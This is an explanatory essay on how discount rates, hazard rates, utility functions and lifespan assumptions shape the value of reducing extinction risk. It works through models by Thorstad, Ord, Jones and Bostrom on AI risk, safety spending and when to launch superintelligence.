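Halving this century's extinction risk is worth half a century of humanity's future, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, if later centuries stay as risky as this one was. The first reduction is ten times as likely to save humanity, but the expected future it saves is a tenth as long. An action that removes a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is high. Cutting this century's risk by 0.1 points is worth 50 years if the risk is 0.2% per century, and six months if it is 20%.

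Even lasting reductions in risk add less value than one might expect. Thorstad calculates that if the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in every future century adds only five ninths of the value of one century, and cutting it by nine tenths adds the value of 45 centuries.

The hazard cancels out only if the rate of pure time preference, ρ, is zero. In the yearly formula, removing a fraction f of one year's hazard h is worth f × v × h ÷ (ρ + h), which equals f × v when ρ is zero. When ρ is 1%, it is 9% of f × v if the hazard is 0.1% a year, and 50% if the hazard is 1%. Greater danger therefore makes prevention more valuable to someone who discounts welfare, although the total never exceeds what Thorstad's formula gives.

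### A dangerous period that ends

Many people who think extinction risk is high also think it will fall once humanity has learned to handle its new technologies. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils". To model this, suppose the risk is r in each of the next N centuries, including this one, and then drops for good, and let F be the value of the safe future that follows. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

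f × c × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × F

The first term, the gain within the dangerous period, is always less than f × c. The second term is the extra chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries and by the value of the future after them. The table gives Thorstad's results, in centuries, for removing a tenth of this century's risk when r is 20%.

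| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3.0 |

If the risk never fell, the same action would be worth 0.1 centuries, or 10 years. Assuming that the risk falls can therefore multiply the value by 1,600, but only if the danger passes quickly, the later risk is tiny, and there is almost no pure time preference. At a ρ of 1%, a future with no risk is worth 100 years, so an action that raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, as here, is worth at most 2 years, compared with 16,000 years in the bottom left corner of the table.

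Thorstad thinks the usual reasons to expect the risk to fall are weak. Humanity may become wiser, but nobody has explained how that would make the risk hundreds of times smaller. Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids, but the philosopher Toby Ord puts all natural risks at 1 in 10,000 over a century, compared with 1 in 6 for all risks. Leopold Aschenbrenner makes an economic argument that as societies grow richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more and more on safety. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments, but objects that it treats consumption as the source of danger, when the main worry is technology, and that it assumes societies spend optimally on safety.

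Carl Shulman, who studies existential risk, replied that Thorstad's conclusion holds only if humanity is almost certain never to reach a lasting safe state. If there is a 50% chance that it will, the expected future is very long. He relied on Weitzman's result, which applies here because the hazard enters the formula in the same way as the discount rate. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, argues that Stern's hazard of 0.1% a year implies about a 90% chance of surviving a century, which is plausible, but less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years, which seems far too low.

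Shulman is right that uncertainty about the hazard makes the expected future longer, but it does not necessarily make reducing today's risk worth more. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 20% in every century or 0.01% in every century. By Thorstad's formula, removing a tenth of today's risk is worth 0.1 centuries in either case, and so 0.1 on average. Multiplying the averages gives a much larger figure. The average risk is 10%, so removing a tenth of it is a reduction of 1 percentage point, and the average value of survival is about 5,000 centuries, which gives 50 centuries. This figure is wrong because it combines the danger of one world with the long future of the other. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad's summary of his argument, warns against combining them this way. The value is large only if the same world is dangerous now and safe later.

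However, even a modest chance of such a world makes prevention much more valuable. A 1% chance of the scenario in the bottom left corner of the table adds 1.6 centuries, 16 times the value without it. Thorstad concedes that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version can make prevention astronomically valuable. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries, a one-in-a-million chance adds more than the 0.1 centuries that prevention is otherwise worth only if the later risk is below about 1 in 6 million per century.

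He says the hypothesis needs positive arguments, because it would be unusual for a quantity that has recently risen to fall to almost nothing forever. He adds that other doubts, such as whether the future will be good, reduce the value further. The danger may also return, and if the risk went back to 20% for one century in every fifty, the 160 centuries in the table would shrink to about 4. Some commenters replied that a 20% risk lasting many centuries would be just as unusual, given how long humanity has already survived.

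Thorstad set aside the possibility that AI ends the dangerous period. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* (2023) examines it by breaking the argument into 18 premises, including that AI with the right aims could deal with all other threats and keep them under control. It puts the probability of the whole story at less than 1%. An estimate based on so many premises is open to the problems with chains of probabilities described earlier, and the report calls the premises placeholders. Even if the estimate is right, the arithmetic above means that a probability just under 1% could still account for most of the value of prevention. Readers then have to decide whether to let such a small probability determine so much of that value.

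### Growth in population or welfare

So far each year has been as valuable as the last. If the population, or the welfare of each person, makes the yearly benefit grow at a rate n, the formula becomes

present value = v ÷ (ρ + h − n)

Each percentage point of growth therefore cancels one percentage point of discounting. With ρ at 1% and h at 0.1%, the future is worth 91 years without growth, 167 years with growth of 0.5%, and 1,000 years with growth of 1%. If growth is 1.1% or more, the sum is infinite.

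Such growth cannot last forever. Thorstad notes that if income per person kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would exceed 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries, and welfare probably grows much more slowly than income. If growth of 1% lasts 500 years and then stops, the future in this example is worth about 450 years. The modeler must therefore also choose how long growth lasts.

In Thorstad's model with constant risk, growth in the value of future centuries adds most to the value of reducing risk when the risk is low. If a century's value is proportional to its number, counting this century as the first, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth half as much as this century when the risk is 20% per century, and 50 times as much as this century when it is 0.2%. If value rises with the square of the number, the same reduction is worth 4.5 times as much as this century at 20% and about 50,000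 times as much at 0.2%.

Discounting reduces the value of the future less if that value arrives in a sudden jump than if it grows steadily. A reader of one of Ord's essays suggests that within five years of a singularity, an explosive acceleration of technology, there could be more than 10²⁰ years of experience in each calendar year. That is over ten billion times today's figure, and discounting at 3% for five years would remove only 14% of it. The suggestion is very speculative, but it illustrates that a high discount rate makes the value of an enormous future small only if most of that value is far off.

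### Comparisons in which the rate cancels

In *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, Ord looked for choices people can agree on whatever their discount rate. He got the idea from an economic model by Charles Jones that weighs the growth AI might bring against the risk of extinction. Pure time preference drops out of that model.

The general argument is short. Let u(t) be the welfare of a typical person at time t, and let w(t) be everything that multiplies it: the discount factor, the size of the population and the chance that humanity has survived until then. The value of the future is

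V = ∫ w(t) × u(t) dt

If a technology permanently makes welfare k times as high, the future is worth k × V. If introducing it also carries an immediate extinction risk x, the gamble is worth taking when (1 − x) × k × V is greater than V, or

x < 1 − 1/k

V cancels out, and so does w(t), so the maximum justified risk is the same whether the discount rate is zero, 3% or declining, however fast the population grows and however dangerous later centuries are, as long as the technology doesn't change these things. A technology that makes life twice as good justifies a risk of up to 50%, and one that makes life ten times as good justifies up to 90%.

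Ord finds the second figure disconcerting, but points out that the formula only compares taking the risk now with never having the technology. Someone dying of thirst might pay a million dollars for a bottle of water, but not if a shop nearby sells one for a dollar. People worried about AI mostly want to develop it more slowly and carefully, and the discount rate matters again for that choice. If a technology would double welfare and the risk is small, a year's delay is worth it when it cuts the risk by more than half the combined rate, which is 0.05 percentage points at a combined rate of 0.1% and 1.5 points at 3%.

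The same reader also objects that many existential catastrophes would leave someone, such as AI systems or a bad group of people, in control of the future instead of ending it. If such a future keeps a constant fraction a of the value V, the largest acceptable risk becomes (k − 1) ÷ (k − a), which still does not depend on the discount rate. The discount rate matters again if the fraction changes over time or if the technology's benefits arrive gradually.

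### What holds at every reasonable rate

All three economists' rates for welfare are below 3%, even after adding a hazard of 20% per century, or about 0.2% a year. At a combined rate of 3%, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth four months of the world's welfare, provided that future years are about as good as present ones. Preventing extinction is therefore very valuable at any of these rates, and a cheap way to reduce the risk is worth taking. If two precautions cost the same, take effect immediately and have no other effects, the one that lowers the risk more is better at any discount rate.

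Raising the discount rate from 0.1% to 3% reduces the value of the future by a factor of thirty. The reviewers of Carlsmith's argument differed by a factor of millions over the probability of catastrophe, so two people who disagree about how much to spend on preventing extinction may disagree mainly about the risk.

The claim that preventing extinction matters astronomically more than anything else fails at some reasonable discount rates. If the value of the future stays steady or grows slowly over time, the claim requires almost no pure time preference and an extinction risk that soon becomes very small. Arvo Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends Thorstad's model with more realistic patterns of risk, different forms of growth and limits on how long a reduction in risk lasts. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty*, which summarises the organisation's research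 on the subject, reports that the value of reducing the risk varies considerably between scenarios and is astronomical "only under a select few assumptions".

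## How do the value of life and the utility function decide how much risk to accept?

Under Ord's rule, a technology that makes life twice as good justifies an extinction risk of up to 50%. But forecasts about AI usually concern income, and doubling someone's income does not make their life twice as good. A modeller therefore needs a utility function, which converts consumption into welfare, and a value for the lives at risk. The Stanford economist Charles Jones uses both in two papers, one on how much risk to accept for faster growth and one on how much to spend on reducing the risk.

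### When to switch off a risky AI

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that people can leave on for as long as they like. While it is on, consumption per person grows by 10% a year, five times the American average of the past 150 years, but each year of use also carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. When people switch it off, growth stops. (*American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper in 2024.)

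With g for the growth rate and δ for the yearly risk, T years of use multiply consumption by e^(gT) and leave a survival chance of e^(−δT). Jones simplifies by having all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. People should keep the AI on until

δ × v = g

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The left side is the expected loss from one more year of use, and the right side is the gain. Both apply to everyone and to all later years, so the population and the discount rate cancel.

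To estimate v, Jones starts from the value of a statistical life, which US agencies put at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year. He puts yearly consumption at about $40,000, so v is about 6. One more year of AI then adds 10% to consumption, against an expected loss equal to 6% of consumption, so it is worth having. A year of life becomes more valuable as people get richer, so v rises, and they should switch the AI off when it reaches 10.

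The break-even risk for switching AI on at all is 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7% a year. Jones therefore finds that people should never start if the risk is 2% a year. This result depends on the consumption figure he assumes. His 2025 paper uses $56,000, which lowers v from 6 to about 4.5 and raises the break-even risk to 2.2%, so people should start at a risk of 2%.

### Constant relative risk aversion

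How long people should leave the AI on depends on how fast v rises, and so on the utility function. Jones uses a standard one with constant relative risk aversion:

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ), or u(c) = ū + ln c when γ is 1

Here c is consumption, with today's level set to 1. Death has a utility of zero, and the constant ū makes life better than death. Jones sets ū so that v is 6 today.

The parameter γ measures both how quickly extra consumption loses value, like η in the Ramsey rule, and how averse someone is to risk. Suppose someone is offered a coin toss that either doubles their consumption permanently or cuts it permanently. They would accept a cut of up to a half if their γ is 1, a third if it is 2, and about a quarter if it is 3. The aversion is "constant" because these fractions are the same for rich and poor.

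| γ | Utility | Years of AI use | Final consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 6 + ln c | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 7 − 1/c | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. With a γ of 2, v rises in step with consumption and reaches 10 once consumption has risen by only 57%. The break-even risk for starting is the same in every row because v is 6 today whatever γ is, so the choice of γ determines when to stop but not whether to start.

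People with different incomes should also accept different levels of risk. With a γ of 2 and 10% growth, the break-even risk is about 4% a year for someone who consumes half the average, and 0.8% for someone who consumes twice the average.

The evidence doesn't settle the value of γ. A blog post, *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, puts measured values at around 1.5, which would mean eight years of AI use and a total risk of 8%. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York points to lower values in slides discussing Jones's second paper. In Jones's model, a 1% rise in income raises the value of a year of life by (γ + 1/v)%, which is about 2.2% when γ is 2. The studies Lashkari cites find a rise of only 0.5 to 1%, which implies a γ of about 0.3 to 0.8.

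When γ is below 1, the model gives a bizarre answer. With a γ of 0.5, v falls from 6 towards 2 as people get richer. It never reaches 10, so the model implies that they should never switch the AI off. Expected utility keeps growing even as the chance that anyone survives shrinks towards zero. Few people would accept that conclusion, and the studies cover only today's incomes, which are a poor guide to a 55-fold increase. But if the studies can't settle γ, it becomes a matter of judgment, and Jones chose 2 or 3 partly because he found the results of lower values unappealing.

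### Why unlimited wealth adds so little

Jones's second model is more realistic about time. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. With AI, it grows by 10% a year forever, but everyone faces a single, immediate risk of extinction. The largest acceptable risk, or cutoff, is

1 − (value of the future without AI ÷ value of the future with AI)

The weight on future welfare falls by 2% a year in this model. One percentage point is the rate of pure time preference minus the birth rate, and the other is the death rate.

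Jones calculated the table's cutoffs for 10% growth, infinite consumption and halved mortality. The other rows apply his formula to different inputs.

| What AI does | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises growth to 10% | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Raises growth to only 4% | 12% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Raises growth to 10%, but only after 20 years | 26% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| Raises growth to 10%, with v at 4.5 instead of 6 | 41% | 6.3% | 2.4% |
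| Makes consumption infinite at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Raises growth to 10% and halves mortality | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

Infinite consumption is worth little more than 10% growth when γ is 2 or 3, because utility then has a ceiling. Jones illustrates the low value of extra consumption in his August 2025 slides with the line "We do not need a 4th flat screen TV". When γ is 2, utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even infinite consumption would make a year of life only a sixth better. People would get much of that improvement without AI, because 2% growth doubles consumption in 35 years and so raises utility to 6.5, halfway to the ceiling. AI would mostly make the rest arrive sooner.

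Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. In this model, Jones set the risk-aversion parameter to 1.01 instead of 1, the value that gives logarithmic utility, so the ceiling is very high but finite.

He has since given a reason to doubt immediate 10% growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that the tasks AI cannot yet do hold back the whole economy, so growth will not be fast until nearly all of them are automated. Software makes up 2% of GDP, so even an infinite amount of it would make people only about 2% richer. The harms could come sooner, for instance if someone used AI to hack the financial system. That order of events lowers the cutoff. In the row with a 20-year delay, it falls by about a quarter with near-logarithmic utility and by more than half with a γ of 2.

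### Why longer lives bring the gain back

Even if the utility of each year has a ceiling, people can still gain by living longer. If AI cured cancer and heart disease and halved the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, life expectancy in the model would double from 100 to 200 years. With a γ of 2, the cutoff would rise from 4.9% to 29%.

Most of that comes from one short calculation. Let r be pure time preference minus the birth rate, and let the death rate fall from m₀ to m₁. If consumption didn't matter at all, the cutoff would be

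1 − (r + m₁) ÷ (r + m₀)

With an r of 1%, this is 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%. Faster growth adds only a few percentage points to that, which is why the cutoffs for γ of 2 and 3 are so close together. Jones explains that mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units" because a person can die of cancer or of AI and cares about the total chance of dying.

A lower discount rate now makes people accept more risk instead of less:

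| r | Cutoff from halving mortality alone |
|---|---|
| 3% | 12.5% |
| 1% | 25% |
| 0% | 50% |
| −0.45% | 91% |

Jones also tried the last value of r, and his full model gives a similar cutoff of about 91% when γ is 2. Without the fall in mortality, the same change in r lowers the cutoff for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%. Someone who cares a lot about the future should therefore accept very little risk from an AI that only makes people rich, but a very high risk from one that makes them live longer.

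Part of this willingness to accept risk comes from counting extra people. The birth rate stays the same in the model, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. Jones replies that his conclusion doesn't depend on this, because an undiscounted sum of welfare still justifies a 50% risk if the same number of people are born each year and live twice as long. That example also doubles the population, though only once. A better defence is that a selfish person who discounts their own future at 1% a year gets the same 25% from the formula, without counting extra people. But the cutoffs far above 25% do rely on giving full weight to people who would not otherwise exist.

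*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* shows that the cutoff for acceptable risk depends heavily on how additional people count toward welfare. It assumes that AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The cutoff is then 52% if welfare is proportional to the number of people, 36% if it is proportional to the logarithm of that number, and 8% if the value of each additional person falls even faster. Jones's original model gives 30% under similar settings.

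### Growth without AI, and a pause

In Jones's first model, incomes stop growing once people switch off the AI. Tom Houlden's online extension of *The AI Dilemma* instead assumes 2% growth without AI. This change shortens the optimal period of AI use from 37 years to 15, given near-logarithmic utility, 10% growth with AI and a yearly risk of 1%.

The discount rate also matters again, because the world without AI now has a growing future to lose. With logarithmic utility, AI use should stop when

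v = (g − g₀) ÷ δ − g₀ ÷ ρ

where g₀ is growth without AI and ρ is the discount rate. That gives 15 years of use at a discount rate of 4%, 10 years at 2%, and none at all at 1%. With a γ of 2, people should not use the AI at any discount rate below 7%. Jones's original result of 4.5 years therefore depends on the assumption that the alternative to AI is stagnation. When AI growth is 30% instead of 10%, adding 2% growth elsewhere matters much less.

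Houlden also tests a six-month pause for safety work, assuming that AI brings 30% growth and that the pause lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause helps only if γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. In the best case, it raises the value of the future by 3.27%. When it doesn't help, the loss from delayed growth outweighs the gain from extra safety, and the value of the future falls by around 0.4%.

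If people can choose the length of the pause, and the risk falls by 10% for each year they wait, the best pause in some cases is 5 or 13 years, which cuts the yearly risk to 0.6% or 0.27% respectively. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code for this test, which had settled on choices that were only locally optimal. With corrected code, pauses are still worthwhile for some settings. All these results assume that waiting makes AI safer at a known rate. Houlden doubts this would happen without investment in safety research.

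### From $10 million a life to $100,000 a person

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes it as given that companies will develop AI and asks what people should pay to make it safer. He begins with a single multiplication. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth

$10,000,000 × 1% = $100,000

per person, which is more than the US GDP per person of about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or between 5% and 6% of GDP.

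Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He does not claim that 4% was the right amount. In 2020, he and two colleagues estimated that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether.

The calculation counts only people who are already alive, so it avoids most of the dispute over discount rates. But $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. The simple version leaves out how much of the risk the money would remove, as Jones acknowledges in his slides.

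### The spending model

In the full model, a person divides income between consumption and safety for a period of T years, at the end of which the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the best choice satisfies

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 a year. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

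Effectiveness changes as spending grows, so Jones specifies a curve. With X for total spending in years of GDP, it amounts to

remaining risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^X]

Here δ₀ is the risk with no safety spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and ξ is the fraction of that share removed by spending one year's GDP. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and T is ten years. Spending a year's GDP therefore lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The baseline also assumes a γ of 2, a discount rate of about 1% a year, and no value for future generations.

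Jones's solution is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. He then changes one input at a time.

| Change to the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
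| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| The risk arrives after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| The risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best budget falls if spending is much less effective, because the money achieves little, and also if it is much more effective, because less money is enough. A tornado chart would therefore show ξ, the effectiveness of spending, as one of the less important inputs, with a bar from 7.2% to 12.5% that lies entirely below the baseline.

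In the Monte Carlo simulation, Jones drew each input independently, with every value in its range equally likely. The risk ranges from 0% to 2%, φ from 0 to 1, ξ from 0 to 0.99, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the period from 5 to 20 years. Over 10 million runs, the average best budget is 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% in 65.1% of runs and zero in 33.1%. If the risk can be as high as 10%, the average rises to 20.7% and the share of runs with a budget of zero falls to 12.8%.

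### The budgets are larger than the benefits

These budgets can't be right, because they cost more than the risk reduction is worth. By Jones's own figures, spending can remove at most half a percentage point of risk in the baseline, and a remaining life is worth about 120 years of consumption after allowing for ageing and discounting. Removing all of that risk is therefore worth about 0.6 years' GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.6 years' GDP and removes only two thirds of that risk.

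The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures safety spending as a share of GDP over a whole ten-year period, but it measures the value of life in single years of consumption. This overstates the benefit tenfold relative to the cost. When both are measured in years, the first dollar of safety spending in the baseline yields about 42 cents of benefit, so the best budget is zero. The best budget also falls to zero in every other row of the table except the last, where counting one future generation still justifies spending about 5% of GDP. In the main Monte Carlo simulation, the share of runs with a best budget of zero rises from a third to more than four fifths.

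Even with the correction, safety spending is worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%, if the other baseline values are right. The baseline risk of 1% is lower than AI researchers' typical estimates in surveys; Jones cites a median of 5% or 10%. At a risk of 5%, the best budget in the corrected model is 8.3% of GDP.

The figures above come from the March 2025 version of the paper, and Jones's slides from that August have the same settings and results. The published chapter's abstract keeps the conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. In an interview with Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026), Jones said he could not give an exact figure but called it "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

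### How much risk does a given sum remove?

A simpler check doesn't use the model. Suppose Americans spend a certain sum every year for ten years, and each of their 340 million lives is worth $10 million. The table shows how much the spending has to reduce extinction risk to be worth its cost.

| Yearly spending | Break-even reduction in risk |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.003 percentage points |
| $100 billion | 0.03 points |
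| $310 billion (1% of GDP) | 0.09 points |
| 5% of GDP | 0.46 points |
| 15.8% of GDP | 1.4 points |

The last figure is larger than the entire 1% risk. The smaller budgets would need to reduce the risk by much less to be justified. Jones describes $100 billion a year as easy to justify. The required reduction of 0.03 percentage points, or 3 in 10,000, sounds modest, but under his baseline curve that budget would reduce the risk by only about 0.01 points.

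Nobody knows whether the amount of extinction risk that a billion dollars removes is closer to 0.001 or 0.1. It has no track record and no agreed way to measure it. By contrast, people's own choices give some evidence of how much they value their lives, and surveys at least record how dangerous AI researchers think AI is. The risk removed per billion dollars is the most important free parameter here because reasonable people could differ over it by a factor of a hundred, whereas Jones's range for the value of a life spans a factor of three.

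The result also depends on how quickly risk falls as spending rises. In Jones's formula, each additional $1 trillion removes the same fraction, about 2%, of the removable risk that remains. If the most cost-effective precautions come first, the first $1 trillion could remove far more, even if spending a whole year's GDP still removed only half. If it removed a tenth, risk would fall by 0.05 percentage points, enough to justify spending $100 billion a year for a decade.

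Spending on AI safety could also increase the risk. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about Jones's paper, asks how much risk reduction a dollar buys and notes that many people in AI safety accuse one another of making the danger worse. Jones's range for ξ starts at zero, so spending never increases the risk in his simulation.

Lashkari raises the same doubt about effectiveness. He adds that safety spending is hard to separate from AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also change how companies build AI. Slowing development to make it safer reduces growth, a loss that is the subject of Jones's first paper but is missing from the second. Lashkari also asks whether people who can't settle on a probability should plan for the worst plausible one. That rule favours spending more when applied to the size of the risk, but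 spending nothing when applied to effectiveness.

### Is extinction worth the sum of individual deaths?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones values extinction risk as the sum of everyone's individual risk of dying. He points out that this treats a 10% chance of extinction the same as the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people think extinction is worse. If they are right, his cutoffs for acceptable risk would be lower.

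Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on the second paper, calls Jones's core conclusion "incontrovertible" but doubts that governments weigh extinction risk this way in practice. Her test case is asteroids, where she generously estimates that the United States has spent about $3 billion on finding dangerous ones and learning to deflect them. She guesses that this halved a risk of 2.4 in a million per year. Over ten years, that saves an expected 4,080 American lives at about $0.75 million each, a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes as Jones's benchmark.

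Her figure is too low, because it counts every strike on an American city as the death of the whole population. Including only asteroids large enough to threaten civilisation raises it to about $1.2 million per life, still far below the benchmark. This is evidence of what governments do, but it doesn't show that they are right. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, only 9% of Americans thought NASA should do no work on asteroid defence.

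One explanation she offers is that the benefits cross borders. A country that pays to prevent extinction protects everyone, so each has a reason to let others pay. But during the pandemic, a government could keep vaccines for its own citizens first. Countries might even respond to American restraint on AI by taking more risks themselves, which would make each dollar of American spending less effective.

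### Spending on safety without longtermism

In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley make a broader case for the same kind of calculation. Longtermists hold that the welfare of future generations should weigh very heavily in today's decisions, and many use this to argue for preventing catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument implies governments should reduce extinction risk even when that demands extreme sacrifices from people alive now, a policy that a democratic government can't adopt.

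Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify spending much more on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI catastrophes. The size of the benefit makes this plausible. If a life is valued at $10 million, lowering the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $3.4 trillion to Americans alone. That figure doesn't count anyone yet to be born, so a government could accept it whatever it thinks about the far future.

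*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses a related model to reach the stronger conclusion that a representative person would devote massive resources to lowering the risk of extinction, and in some cases would prefer that nobody develop transformative AI.

The cost-benefit approach supports spending only until the next dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety for people now alive, a limit the longtermist argument lacks. In the corrected version of Jones's baseline, even the first dollar buys less than that, so the approach supports no spending. A longtermist would still spend given the same numbers, so the two approaches agree on whether to spend only if safety work is effective enough or the risk is high enough.

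## How do lifespan and safety-progress assumptions decide when to build superintelligence?

If waiting makes it safer to launch superintelligence, people have to choose when to launch as well as how much risk to accept. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) calculates the best launch date. He counts only people already alive, and compares them to a patient considering risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. An early operation is more likely to go wrong, but the patient may die waiting for a safer one. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure ageing and disease.

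### A break-even risk of 97%

The first model allows only two choices, launching now or never. Let L₀ be the average remaining life without superintelligence, L₁ the average with it, and x the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching gives people a longer expected life if

(1 − x) × L₁ > L₀, or x < 1 − L₀/L₁

Bostrom sets L₀ at 40 years, roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age of just over 30. For L₁, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. Such a person has about a 0.07% chance of dying in a year, and at that constant rate people would live about 1,400 years on average. These values give a break-even risk of 97%.

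If L₁, the remaining life expectancy after a successful launch, is 200 years, the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe is 80%. It falls to 60% at 100 years and 33% at 60 years. Doubling the quality of life after launch has the same effect as doubling its length, so it would raise the 33% to 67%.

### How long to wait for safety

In the second model, safety research lowers the risk while people wait. Let p be the risk of launching today, r the rate at which research reduces it, m₀ the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ the rate after it (1/1,400). Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people who would have survived the launch die in the meantime. The two effects balance when the risk is

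p* = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

People should launch once the risk has fallen to p*. If the risk starts at p₀, that takes ln(p₀ ÷ p*) ÷ r years, or no time if p₀ is already below p*.

If launching superintelligence now carries a 20% risk of death, and that risk falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers it by 2 percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and four fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting also loses 2% of people. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, and the best delay is only eight months.

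| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Delay from 20% | Delay from 50% | Delay from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | none | none | none |
| 0.1% | 93% | none | none | 17 years |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

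This table takes its delays from Bostrom's, but gives 31 years where his gives 14.3. A reader who recoded the model found that 14.3 was a misprint.

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If progress is very slow, a year's wait reduces the risk too little to make up for the people who die of ordinary causes in that year. If it is very fast, the risk is soon so low that waiting longer gains little. With a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is longest, at 9.6 years, when the risk falls by about 8% a year.

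Nobody has measured the rate of safety progress, so modelers have to assume one. If the initial risk is 50%, the best delay can be zero or nearly ten years, depending on the rate they choose.

### A death rate that is too high

Bostrom's 2.5% annual death rate comes from his assumption that people die at a constant rate, not from measurement. A constant rate of 1/40 a year does give an average of 40 more years of life, but it also implies about 205 million deaths in the first year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the world's population. Most people alive today will die decades from now, when they are old, so a short delay would lead to far fewer deaths than the model assumes.

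The formula for p* holds even if the death rate changes over time, as long as m₀ is the rate at the moment of launch. For people now alive, that rate will rise slowly as they age. If the death rate at launch is between 0.76% and 1% and the launch risk falls by a tenth each year, the best risk to launch at is 6 to 8% instead of 19%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay is then about 9 to 11 years instead of eight months, and if it starts at 50%, the best delay is 17 to 20 years instead of 9.4. This correction changes the result more than most of the refinements Bostrom adds next, which all keep the death rate constant.

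### Discounting, quality and the value of extra years

Bostrom adds three refinements, each on top of the last. The first discounts future years of life by 3% a year. The second doubles the quality of life after the launch. The third makes each extra year worth less than the one before.

| Model | Break-even risk if safety never improves | Delay from 20%, risk falls 10% a year | Delay from 50%, risk falls 1% a year | Delay from 50%, risk falls 10% a year |
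|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 8 months | none | 9.4 years |
| With 3% discounting | 44% | 2.6 years | 29 years | 11.3 years |
| And life twice as good | 72% | none | none | 6.7 years |
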